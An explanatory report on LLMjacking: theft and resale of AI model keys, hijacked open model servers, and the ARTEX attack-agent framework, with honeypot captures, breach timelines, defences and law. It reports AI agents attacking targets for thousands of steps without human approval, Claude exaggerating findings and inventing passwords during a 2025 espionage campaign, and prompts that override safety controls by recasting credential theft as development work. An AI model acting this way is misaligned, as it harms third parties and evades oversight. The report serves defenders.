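Attackers can steal API keys through poisoned packages and captured gateways. With a working key, they can sell access to the model or run their own AI tools. In 2024 LLMjackers mostly sold access. In 2026 several security companies recorded attackers using stolen model access to plan break-ins, some of which were meant to obtain more keys.

### The first cases

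Brucato (2024) introduced the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. An attacker had broken into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and copied cloud credentials from it. The attacker then tried them on ten cloud-hosted model services. Sysdig, Brucato's employer, concluded that the attacker meant to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid for it.

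According to Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation*, the attackers used a script that tested credentials without running any real queries, probably to avoid attention. One way to do this is to send a request with an invalid setting. The service returns an error about the setting if the account has access to the model, and a permissions error if it doesn't. The attackers then put the working accounts behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts buyers' requests and forwards them through the stolen accounts. The buyers never see the credentials, so they can't use the accounts without the seller.

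Sysdig calculated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, though this was a worst-case estimate rather than an actual bill. Buyers seem to have used the access mostly for harmless purposes. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that requests had risen tenfold by July 2024 and that most were for role-play. Many came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where the big AI companies restrict access. By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* also cited complaints from victims on social media.

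### Finding keys and open servers

The trade has since become much more expensive for its victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published with Mandiant on 2 November 2026, describes fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia-Pacific.

Most of these thefts began with a cloud credential rather than a model key, according to The Hacker News. The thieves used GitHub tokens, stolen login sessions and the keys of service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. One group, UNC6993, also ran a fake page that invited people to join a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and asked them to paste back a block of data that contained their current session token. With that token, UNC6993 needed no password or second factor.

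A cloud credential with broad permissions is worth more than a model API key because a thief can use it to create new keys. In one intrusion that Sysdig investigated, the attacker found credentials in public cloud storage and spread to 19 identities in the victim's AWS account. The attacker used the victim's access to commercial models, then started GPU instances to train their own model.

Someone who finds an open model server can use it without stealing anything first. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, sells fraud detection to AI providers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked which models were available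 or whether the server was working. Requests for a model to write something came from only about 6% of the addresses.

Many clients sent prompts to test the model. The most common test was a riddle about sheep, with new numbers each time so that a decoy couldn't pass by replaying a stored answer. Others asked the model what it really was. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times and asked for a reply that included the word "router". The client was probably a relay service checking that one of its sources still worked.

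### Ten seconds from theft to use

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, measured how quickly thieves try what they steal. The researcher, who helps run a small network of honeypots, planted files that looked like forgotten settings. The files contained canary credentials. These were working Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials that permitted almost nothing and raised an alarm when anyone used them.

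Over six days, attackers using machines rented from Google Cloud stole just over 50 sets of credentials. They checked a list of places where developers keep model keys, including the settings files of Claude, Cursor and Aider. They disguised their traffic as AI companies' web crawlers and constantly changed names to look like many different visitors. Site owners can detect this by checking the visitor's IP address, since the real crawlers don't come from rented Google machines.

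On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Within ten seconds it sent 19 requests to Nova Micro, the cheapest of Amazon's Nova models, and AWS refused them all. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one set and tried it ten seconds later, and AWS refused that attempt too.

hrbrmstr suggests that the thief might have wanted to resell the keys, use them himself or find out what else they opened. Nineteen requests for 17 sets is about one each, which looks more like a test than an attempt to get work done. A simple script could do all this, so the speed is not evidence of an AI agent. A second operator who used some of the stolen credentials showed no interest in models and checked how many emails and text messages the account could send.

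Amazon has seen an AI agent move equally fast. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent got decoy credentials from a fake MCP server and tested them within ten seconds.

Nightly key rotation looks slow compared with these times, because a thief can use a key that leaks at nine in the morning for most of the day.

### Resale, and the risk to buyers

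Buyers of stolen access often can't tell that it is stolen. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited AI use for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys. A low price alone wouldn't prove that, because attackers also get premium access by registering accounts automatically and using up one free trial after another, as Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May.

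Buyers of stolen access are also at risk. In August, SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* described a honeypot that someone had found and added to a service offering "free" models. A stranger's coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, the contents of its working folders and a list of its tools. The honeypot only recorded this, but a criminal running it could have replied with tool calls, which the agent might have run on the stranger's machine. Lenhard's decoys received requests that tried to replace the model they were serving, and such a replacement could be used for the same purpose.

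Thieves can also obtain any passwords in those prompts. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing canary credentials and links, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Third parties later used some of the credentials. Dragos reported break-ins at providers and unauthorised reading of prompts by companies that resell model capacity. Credentials can therefore leak outside the black market too, and a company can lose a key without anyone breaking into its own systems.

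### Stolen models that plan attacks

An attacker who uses a stolen model himself gets free computing and is harder to detect, because the provider sees the victim's account instead of his. If the provider bans the account for abuse, the victim loses access. If the model runs on the victim's own server, no provider sees the prompts. Google suspects that UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, wanted this kind of privacy. SiliconANGLE reports that the group was suspected of running openly published models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, and Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, notes that the victims supplied the computing power.

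When attackers use a stolen commercial key, its owner is billed for the usage unless the provider agrees to cancel the bill and absorb the cost. When they use an open server, its owner pays for the extra electricity and gets slower answers, but may never notice because no invoice arrives for the usage.

Attackers who use stolen model access give up some secrecy. An agent framework sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every request, so whoever controls the server can read all of it. Researchers saw inside several attack tools this way in 2026.

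Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used its decoys in this way between March and May. Two ran penetration-testing agents, which look for weaknesses in other systems. The third used an OpenAI Codex agent to reverse-engineer websites. According to Zenity, one of the penetration-testing agents was attacking a live French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

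In June, *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reported a tool that used an open Ollama server to choose which of its targets' weaknesses to attack, write exploits and search captured files for passwords. The operator worked for about eight and a half hours on the first day and kept rewriting the instructions. The tool requested seven models by name, including three commercial models that Ollama can't supply. Clark infers that the operator had built it to work with any provider and then pointed it at a free server.

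All the targets were on private networks, and some were in an address range used by HackTheBox, a training site for hackers. The operator may have been a student or a legitimate tester who didn't want to pay for a model. Clark acknowledges this possibility but points out that using someone else's server without permission is still illegal.

#### Symantec's capture

A Symantec honeypot posing as an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the senders were looking for models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed settings files. In the summer of 2026, one sender submitted the full instructions for an attack agent, apparently believing that a hijacked model would carry them out. Symantec published its analysis on 21 October.

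From the accounts in Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, and Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the agent was supposed to work like this:

1. The operators look for exposed model servers, gateways, test systems and MCP servers. Most AI tools use the same interface as OpenAI's API, so one scanner can find them all.
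2. Their software sends the hijacked model a goal and descriptions of about 74 tools.
3. The model directs these tools against other victims for up to 100,000 steps, without a human approving any of them.

The tools could scan the internet, exploit common web software such as Django and Laravel, copy databases, collect credentials, control a network of infected machines and install cryptocurrency miners. The model's owner would therefore have paid for the planning of attacks on other people.

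The instructions also included attempts to override the safety controls of commercial models, partly by presenting credential theft as ordinary development work. The operators would have needed such an override whenever the hijacked service passed requests to a commercial model. A day later, a second request from a different address contained a disguised script to install mining software, hide it and erase the logs. The script was apparently written for camera servers.

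The honeypot ran none of this, so the capture shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether it could do it. The 100,000 steps are an upper limit, and nobody knows whether a hijacked model would have stayed on task for that long. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques but argues that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs, which seems right if the agent works.

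The limit helps explain why the operators wanted someone else to pay. If each step sends 20,000 tokens of instructions and history, and the price is assumed to be $1 per million tokens, a full run costs $2,000.

#### Amazon's capture

In November CJ Moses reported on the AWS Security Blog that between 3 October and 5 November MadPot, Amazon's network of honeypots, had captured the working memory of agents built on ARTEX. According to GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026), some of the honeypots imitated a widely used chat API, and the agents treated them as real models. The agents sent these honeypots their instructions, tool results and notes on the progress of each campaign.

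The attackers mainly wanted to steal API keys. They targeted gateways such as LiteLLM, One API and New API, and programs for building AI applications, such as Dify, Langflow and RAGFlow. They took over installations whose owners had never finished setup, and tried LiteLLM's default master key. They also searched GitHub, npm, PyPI and packaged programs for keys that developers had left behind.

The agents sorted the keys into three grades: leads, working keys, and keys whose balance or similar details they had checked. The attackers then loaded stolen keys into their own gateway, which supplied the model for agents searching for more keys.

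This is better evidence than Symantec's capture of stolen access helping attackers commit further theft, because it comes from campaigns in progress. However, the agents assigned the grades themselves, and agents make mistakes in their notes. Amazon is moderately confident that several groups linked to China were responsible, based on details such as prompts in simplified Chinese and Chinese time-zone settings. Anyone can fake these details, so they don't justify much more than moderate confidence.

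Some of the agents instead tried to fool the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges with live deepfake video, produced at 11.5 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card. The identity-checking company's servers rejected every recorded attempt. Amazon considers the attackers' methods familiar but thinks their speed and persistence have changed.

### When theft pays for itself

Three quantities determine whether such a cycle can sustain itself. B is the dollar value of the model use the thief gets from one key before it stops working. C is the cost of a successful theft, including the failed attempts before it. k is the average number of working keys per successful theft, which can be below one because many stolen files contain only dead keys.

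Each theft costs C and brings in model use worth kB. If the thief spends all of it on further thefts, his budget is multiplied by kB/C in every round, so it grows when

kB/C > 1

Suppose, with invented values, that a theft costs C = $100, a fraction k = 0.4 of thefts yield a working key, and each working key gives B = $500 of model use. Five thefts then cost $500 and yield two working keys on average, which give $1,000 of model use, twice the cost. If the attacker puts all of the gains into further thefts, a budget of $100 becomes $200 after one round and $3,200 after five.

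Real thieves will do worse than this for several reasons. They use up the easiest targets first, which raises C. Several thieves may find the same key in a public GitHub repository, and then they have to share B. They also use some of the stolen access for projects that yield no keys, such as the deepfakes.

The formula also assumes that stolen model access can directly cover the expenses of a theft. This is roughly true if the thief's main expense is running agents. But he needs cash to rent servers and internet addresses, and to get it he has to sell access at a discount. If he gets a tenth of the official price, a $500 key brings in $50 and the ratio falls to 0.2. With these numbers, he could expand on stolen keys alone if his main expense were running agents, but not if he had to pay cash for everything.

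Attackers can find open servers for almost no money, but many of these servers are worth little. A home computer that generates 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, worth about 43 cents at an assumed price of ten cents per million. An attacker who needs a strong model for thousands of steps has good reason to prefer a company's API key.

### Spending caps and revocation

A company can't do much about C or about k at other companies, but it can lower B for its own keys. A hard spending cap does this directly. Revocation does it by limiting the time, since B is then the thief's rate of spending multiplied by how long the key works. With C and k as before, theft stops paying for itself when B falls below C/k, or $250:

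| Thief's spending per hour | Time until the company cancels the key | Hard cap | B | kB/C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 5 hours | None | $500 | 2 |
| $100 | 1 hour | None | $100 | 0.4 |
| $4,200 | 10 minutes | None | $700 | 2.8 |
| $4,200 | 10 minutes | $50 | $50 | 0.2 |

Running up Google's $100,000 in a day takes a rate of about $4,200 an hour. At that rate, the company would have to cancel the key within three and a half minutes. Fast revocation therefore helps against slow thieves, but the company also needs a cap to protect itself against fast ones.

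Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* recommends hard spending caps and keys that work only for the necessary models and projects. It also advises companies to check the provider's records for unfamiliar addresses, unusual models and sudden spending, because a thief will use the key elsewhere and that use won't appear in the company's own application logs. Many cloud budgets send an alert when spending passes a limit but don't stop it, and the billing data behind them can be hours old.

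When a thief uses up a spending cap, the company's own service stops too. A company that legitimately spends $10,000 a day can't set a cap of $50, but it can divide its spending among many keys, each with its own limit, so that one theft stops only one application.

Cancelling a stolen key may not be enough if the thief got it through a broader cloud credential, since the thief can use that credential to create another key. Google saw some attackers generate new access keys from an employee's stolen credentials, and others use service accounts to issue themselves temporary credentials with more privileges. The victim has to cut off the identity the attacker is using and then look for any others the attacker has created.

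Canary credentials, which are decoy keys, lower k. If they make up half of the keys a thief collects, k drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the ratio in the first row of the table falls to 1. The effect is smaller in practice, because a thief who tests every key within ten seconds wastes little on the decoys. The company gains more from the alarm set off when a decoy is tested. Within the same ten seconds, it learns that someone has read its files and that it should cancel the real keys stored nearby.

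## Agent frameworks used as attack tools, and attacks on those tools

An attacker with a stolen model key still needs software that turns the model's answers into actions. Offensive agent frameworks, which security testers use to look for weaknesses in systems whose owners have agreed to the test, do this. In autumn 2026, criminals and state-backed groups used the same frameworks without permission. The best known is ARTEX, which anyone could download for free. It was easy to attack, partly because many operators left it open to the internet and partly because it runs files that its targets supply.

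### What a framework adds to a script

A traditional attack script follows fixed steps, such as trying 500 common passwords on a login page and recording any that work. The script fails if the site has moved its login page, and a person has to decide what to do with any password that works. An agent framework lets a language model make such decisions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) examined 36 general-purpose systems and found recurring parts, including a planner, a memory and a layer that connects the model to security tools.

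The planner divides a goal into tasks and updates the task list as results come in. If one task turns up a password, the planner can add a task to try it elsewhere. Some systems assign planning and execution to different agents. According to *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), this separation narrows the executing agent's choices and makes that agent less likely to switch back and forth between approaches.

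The tool layer runs scanners and exploits and returns their output. In early systems, the model wrote commands as text and a program parsed the replies, so a small change in a tool's output format could break the system. Newer systems package their tools in a uniform way. TermiAgent, one of the systems in the survey, packages 1,378 exploits this way and covers 694 flaws that let an attacker run code, compared with 468 in Metasploit, the standard collection.

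Memory records the machines, accounts and passwords found so far. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so without this record it would lose track of a password found hours earlier in a long attack.

Some frameworks also check results. In the system tested in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a validator compares each result with a success criterion and decides whether the agent should continue, retry or stop. A fixed script can do this too, but only for outcomes its programmer foresaw. The validator can approve a step that failed, because much of its evidence is output from the target, which the target's owner can fake.

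*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) measured how much some of these parts help by switching them off. With GPT-5.2, a model about a year old, better tools raised the score on a set of web challenges from 54 to 68. On a practice network of Windows machines, the agent took over only two machines with or without them. Memory raised the web score from 77 to 85. It also raised the number of Windows machines taken over from three to four, because the agent needed to remember passwords to get into the fourth.

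The improved agent also abandoned a line of attack after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for an earlier version, and successfully changed direction 2.6 times per machine instead of 0.4. This ability to change course may be the biggest difference from a script, which can't detect that an approach is failing.

### From Claude Code to ARTEX

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group broke into a few of them. Its operators had connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools through MCP and told the model it was working for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up passwords, so the operators had to check its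 results.

That group had to build its own attack system around a general product, but others were already publishing such systems. HexStrike, released in 2025, uses MCP to give a model access to more than 150 security tools. By early September, the security company Check Point had found criminals discussing how to use it against new flaws in Citrix equipment. Strix, also from 2025, runs a team of agents that must demonstrate a flaw before they report it. Its makers offer it to developers for testing their own applications.

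ARTEX combines this kind of automation with a web page for running many attacks at once. A developer called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the operator describes a goal in ordinary language and the agents do most of the rest. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, among others.

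Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts in 2025 because they were using its model through its own service. Bans are less effective against ARTEX because an operator who loses one account can switch to another provider. Attackers' installations mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and, according to the FBI, showed no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing.

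But general agents remain useful to attackers. Wiz's researchers have seen attacks that used Hermes, a general-purpose agent program, as well as attacks that used the attackers' own software or purpose-built frameworks such as HexStrike, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. A platform can remove a purpose-built framework, but not a coding assistant, with little loss to people outside security.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which Microsoft associates with China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which it associates with North Korea. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that another of the six, Storm-3358, is after money and began using ARTEX against financial firms in October. Some operators had ARTEX search GitHub for secrets that programs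 use to log in to other services. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents then using these secrets inside the companies whose secrets were exposed.

The best-documented harm is the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms. The other large figure in the FBI's alert of 13 November is less certain. The alert stated that a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer accounts. According to the version reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers only tried to sign in to those accounts. The later wording is presumably a correction, and the attackers could have entered far fewer accounts.

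Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treats agent frameworks such as ARTEX as the start of highly automated intrusion. Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. These frameworks do not operate stealthily. In one case Google investigated, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the victim's staff.

### The autumn 2026 breaches

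#### Nine AI developer platforms

AI developer platforms host customers' AI applications or sell tools for building them, so they hold many other companies' keys. On 30 October, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms that had disclosed security incidents that month. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google.

They write that all the public reports describe intruders searching programs' environment settings for secrets, especially secrets that gave access to AI. Few of the reports list what the intruders got. The table labels AI use "inferred" if the company reported signs of an agent, and "suspected" if the main reason to suspect AI is that the case resembles others.

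| Platform | Disclosed | AI use | Cause given by the company | What was taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Inferred, from signs of an "agent swarm" | Stolen credentials | Not itemised |
| Andromeda | 9 October | Suspected; the company called it part of an "industry-wide attack" | None reported | Not itemised |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Suspected | Stolen credentials | Not itemised |
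| Lightning AI | 15 October | Suspected | Stolen credentials | Not itemised |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | Inferred, from signs of an "agent swarm" | An old system | API keys; some users later reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars |
| Railway | 20 October | Suspected | A flaw in its build system that gave the intruder more rights | Allegedly cryptocurrency keys, which thieves used to take about $371,000 |
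| Warp | 23 October | Inferred, from signs of an "agent swarm" | An outside supplier | Logs of AI agents and data on users' activity |
| CommandCode | 28 October | Suspected | None reported | Not itemised |
| Northflank | 30 October | Suspected | None reported | Not itemised |

None of the nine counts as confirmed, since that would require evidence such as the agent's own instructions or logs. The companies inferred an "agent swarm" from fast, parallel activity, which well-written scripts can also produce. OpenCode and CommandCode said that the attackers wanted access to models for distillation. If so, that explains why they chose these victims but not how they got in.

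Zeabur announced that it would close because of the incident. Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack disclosed breaches within days of Wiz's post. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that WorkOS had also disclosed a breach.

Wiz also traced two companies' stolen keys for Amazon's AI service to a breach at one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested both keys in a one-minute sweep that covered several organisations. For the next few days, a small program called each key between 14 and 120 times a day, presumably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone tried one of the keys on models from many companies, checked the account's limits and started heavy use 22 seconds later. Over 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests, more than seven a second, and about 90% of them succeeded.

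The owner therefore had four days to cancel the key and prevent nearly all the cost. To do so, it would have needed to know about the breach or notice a few dozen unfamiliar requests a day.

#### Twenty more incidents, and one campaign

*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counted another twenty related incidents by 23 November. Wiz considers these disclosures part of the same trend, but an AI agent may not have carried out all twenty attacks. Wiz's incident response team was also getting three times as many requests for help. Some of that increase may have come from companies that had read about the attacks and wanted reassurance.

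The evidence of AI use is stronger in a campaign that Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester, one of about a dozen it is tracking. Between late October and mid-November, Wiz connected it to more than a dozen organisations, with varying confidence. The attacks shared an unusual build of a program for controlling Amazon's cloud, overlapping sets of internet addresses, and a task number that rose from one victim to the next. The operator attacked one organisation from more than 220 addresses, most of them rented home connections, so blocking individual addresses achieved little.

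The agents tried stolen credentials, open file storage, sign-up pages and password resets, all at the same time. In the one successful break-in that Wiz describes, the attack then took two paths:

1. Stolen credentials opened the victim's private code. The agents added new branches to it, which caused the company's build system to run their instructions. The cloud trusted the build system, so the agents could collect its secrets and copy them out.
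2. A stolen token from one application let the agents start a program with full access to the machine underneath. There they found tokens belonging to other programs. One of these could read the secrets of the system that installs software, which gave them control of the whole cluster.

The agents labelled much of what they created with the word "pentest" and a serial number. A human intruder would be unlikely to do this, although someone imitating ARTEX could. Together with the rising task number, the labels make the use of an agent framework very likely. They don't identify the operator, since hundreds of people have their own copies of ARTEX. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, listed similar signs, such as the word "artex" in file names, and warned that attackers change these labels.

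### Consoles left open to the internet

Operators control ARTEX through a web console. ARTEX originally exposed it to the whole internet by default, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many operators left it that way, often with the default password. Anyone who got in could see the operator's targets and results.

On 8 October the developer removed the code from GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers then searched internet scans for the small icon that every copy of the console displays. They identified 8,427 exposed consoles between June and 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. An English translation was posted on GitHub the day the original was removed, and by late November people had copied it there more than 6,900 times.

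The total is a count of internet addresses, so it includes some consoles twice, and many belong to researchers and companies' own security testers. Half of all the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the last week. The FBI's figure of just over 1,600 in early November counted only consoles exposed around that time, so it doesn't contradict the larger total.

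The removal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but the numbers don't show that it made ARTEX spread faster. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, but 831 had appeared by the time of the removal. Nearly all of them must have appeared in September and early October, so use was already growing fast. News of the attacks probably attracted more users afterwards, regardless of the removal.

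Defenders have learned a lot about the operators from open consoles and carelessly stored files. The FBI's information about which models attackers prefer comes from the attackers' own installations. In one case, Wiz could see an attack from both sides because it had the operator's leaked logs and the victim's records. An ARTEX agent that published malware on Hugging Face exposed its API key and task list, and Amazon's decoy models captured the working notes of other agents. All this evidence comes from operators who made mistakes, and more careful ones may choose different models and targets.

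Operators also have to trust whoever supplied their copy. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that one circulating copy contained a backdoor. The claim appears only in this small outlet and needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because people who download a hacking tool from a stranger after its developer has withdrawn it are easy targets for a backdoored copy.

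### Traps for attacking agents

#### Code that runs on the attacker's side

Outsiders can get in through a console the operator left open. In late November, two security companies showed that a target can also get in through the agent. NebuSec, in San Francisco, built seven fake web services called ArtexPot and sent unmodified copies of ARTEX to attack them. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) explains how the fake services work.

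One decoy appears to expose its source code publicly. When the agent rebuilds the code with a standard tool, a flaw in that tool lets a file from the decoy run commands. Three others hide a program inside data that an agent would normally open, such as a backup in the pickle format. The remaining three offer working passwords only to visitors who run the decoy's own helper program. The agent recognised the risk but ran the program anyway.

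NebuSec tested the first six decoys with two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, running each model three times per decoy. NebuSec's code ran inside ARTEX's container in 33 of the 36 runs, usually within three minutes and once after 27 seconds. The seventh decoy worked in all eight runs, but NebuSec had designed it using what it learned from the first 36. NebuSec counted a run as successful only if the agent's container completed four further tasks with code written after the connection opened.

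In version 0.3.15, which NebuSec tested, every part of ARTEX shared one container with full administrator rights inside it. Access to that container was valuable to an attacker because it held the operator's model key, the database password and the key that signs console logins, and nothing restricted outgoing connections. NebuSec didn't show a way from the container to the rest of the operator's machine.

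Plain instructions didn't get the agents to run planted files. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), NebuSec planted eight texts that told the agent to download and run a file. The agent downloaded seven of the files but ran none. ArtexPot differs from prompt injection because a model trained to distrust strangers' instructions can still open a stranger's backup with a tool that runs whatever is inside. Better models might refuse the helper programs, but safe file handling has to be built into the framework.

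*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes how Baldur Security, a Danish company that tests other companies' defences, got into ARTEX by deceiving its agent. Joensen first created a name under Baldur's own web address that pointed back to whatever machine looked it up. ARTEX took the name for part of the target and started attacking itself, at its operator's expense. Joensen then planted a fake key that led the agent to a script. The agent refused to run the script because it looked unsafe, but ran it after Baldur's server returned misleading errors that resembled an ordinary technical problem. This gave Baldur control inside the container. It was a single run with one model, GLM-5.3, so it shows that the trick is possible but not how often it works.

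The first half of that experiment should also worry honest testers. Companies often have old internet names that now lead to someone else's server, and Joensen saw ARTEX quickly rationalize treating lookalike companies as targets. A code review by Café Security Research suggests that nothing stopped it because ARTEX skips the step at which a person could approve an action and applies a test's limits to its own records, not to the commands its agents run.

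#### Decoys that raise an alarm

A company can defend itself without running anything on the attacker's machine. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026), Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested a fork of ARTEX in a copy of a company's Amazon cloud. Tracebit gave the agents an account with few rights and placed canaries in the environment. It also planted nine traps meant to mislead a language model, including a fake security report that listed real weaknesses as honeypots.

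The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs:

| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached a goal | Median time to the goal in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
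| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

With the canaries and traps in place, 11 of the 59 runs (19%) reached a goal, such as gaining more rights or opening protected data, compared with 58 of 60 (97%) without them. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the canaries and traps were tested together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused it. A company that copied only one or two might get much less protection.

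A canary produces one alarm and identifies the account to shut down, while an ordinary log doesn't give a defender a clear place to start. In one real intrusion that Tracebit cites from Google's research, a single ARTEX agent produced 240 log entries while trying to get from a database to the server beneath it. With GPT-5.6 Cyber, the canary's alarm typically came about 11 minutes before the only successful run reached its goal. Few companies have someone who can investigate and respond that fast. The FBI therefore advises companies to cancel stolen credentials and cut off affected machines automatically, then have staff review the decision later.

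### How far the laboratory results carry over

NebuSec's success rate of 92% (33 out of 36) may not hold for a company using ArtexPot, because the agents in the test were told to attack the decoys. A real agent may have hundreds of targets and never open a decoy. NebuSec also chose the six scenarios after studying how ARTEX handles data. The result can't be used to compare the two models because NebuSec gave them different tasks.

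The default settings are a better reason to expect the traps to have some success outside the laboratory. NebuSec's traps depend on an operator running ARTEX as supplied, and the thousands of exposed consoles suggest that many do. However, it would not be difficult for a fork's developer to give each task its own temporary container and store the keys elsewhere. The traps might still run code, but the container would hold nothing worth taking. ARTEX also changes fast. ReversingLabs has already found 11 forks among 184 operators' copies, and a trap built for version 0.3.15 may not work on next month's fork.

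Tracebit's canaries should last longer, because they depend on how agents behave inside a network and not on a flaw in the program. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to interact with things to find out what they are. Its developers can make it suspicious, and *Rouxii* (2026) describes a testing agent built to expect honeypots. A suspicious agent will trigger fewer honeypots, but if it avoids every password it finds, it will also miss the real ones.

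The misleading texts are probably the least durable defense. Once attackers know that companies plant fake security reports, they can tell the agent to disregard them. Some defenders are already looking for more convincing decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes honeypots that lead an autonomous attacker into an isolated shadow system, where it can keep working without reaching anything real.

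### Legal limits on striking back

David repeats NebuSec's warning that unauthorised "hacking back" is illegal in many jurisdictions. NebuSec built its public honeypot to collect only basic information and then disconnect.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It makes an exception for the authorised work of police and intelligence agencies, but not for victims defending themselves. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception for victims in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill passed. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no general exception for self-defence either.

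Canaries and misleading texts carry fairly little legal risk for a company, since they stay on its own systems and affect only people who shouldn't be there. Code that runs in the attacker's container is much riskier. The company could argue that the intruder stole the file and chose to open it, but its code would still be running on someone else's computer without permission, which is what the law is meant to prevent. Logging in to an exposed console with the default password has the same problem, even though it takes no skill, while counting consoles by their icon does not.

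This caution is also practical because attackers often work from machines they have taken over, so the container may be running on another victim's server, such as a hospital's. A company that wiped the container could destroy that victim's data along with the evidence. It would do better to record what it can on its own systems and give the details to the police and the model's provider, which can lawfully cut off the attacker's account.

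### For and against publishing such tools

Offensive frameworks are also useful to defenders. A company that tests its systems once a year learns only how they held up against a human attacker on that date. The FBI now recommends automated testing so that companies find weak points before an attacker's agents do. Small companies can't afford a team of experts, and a free tool may be their only option. Publishing ARTEX also helped outsiders study it. Café Security Research could find its weaknesses by reading the code, and NebuSec could test its own traps on the same version that criminals were using.

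The main argument against publication is that it most helps attackers who couldn't have built such a system themselves. The FBI says that ARTEX lets attackers with little expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Publication probably changes little for groups like the 2025 espionage group, which showed that a state can build its own system around a commercial coding assistant, although it saves them work. Defenders gain less from the same speed, because finding a hundred weaknesses in a night doesn't help a company that can fix only five a week.

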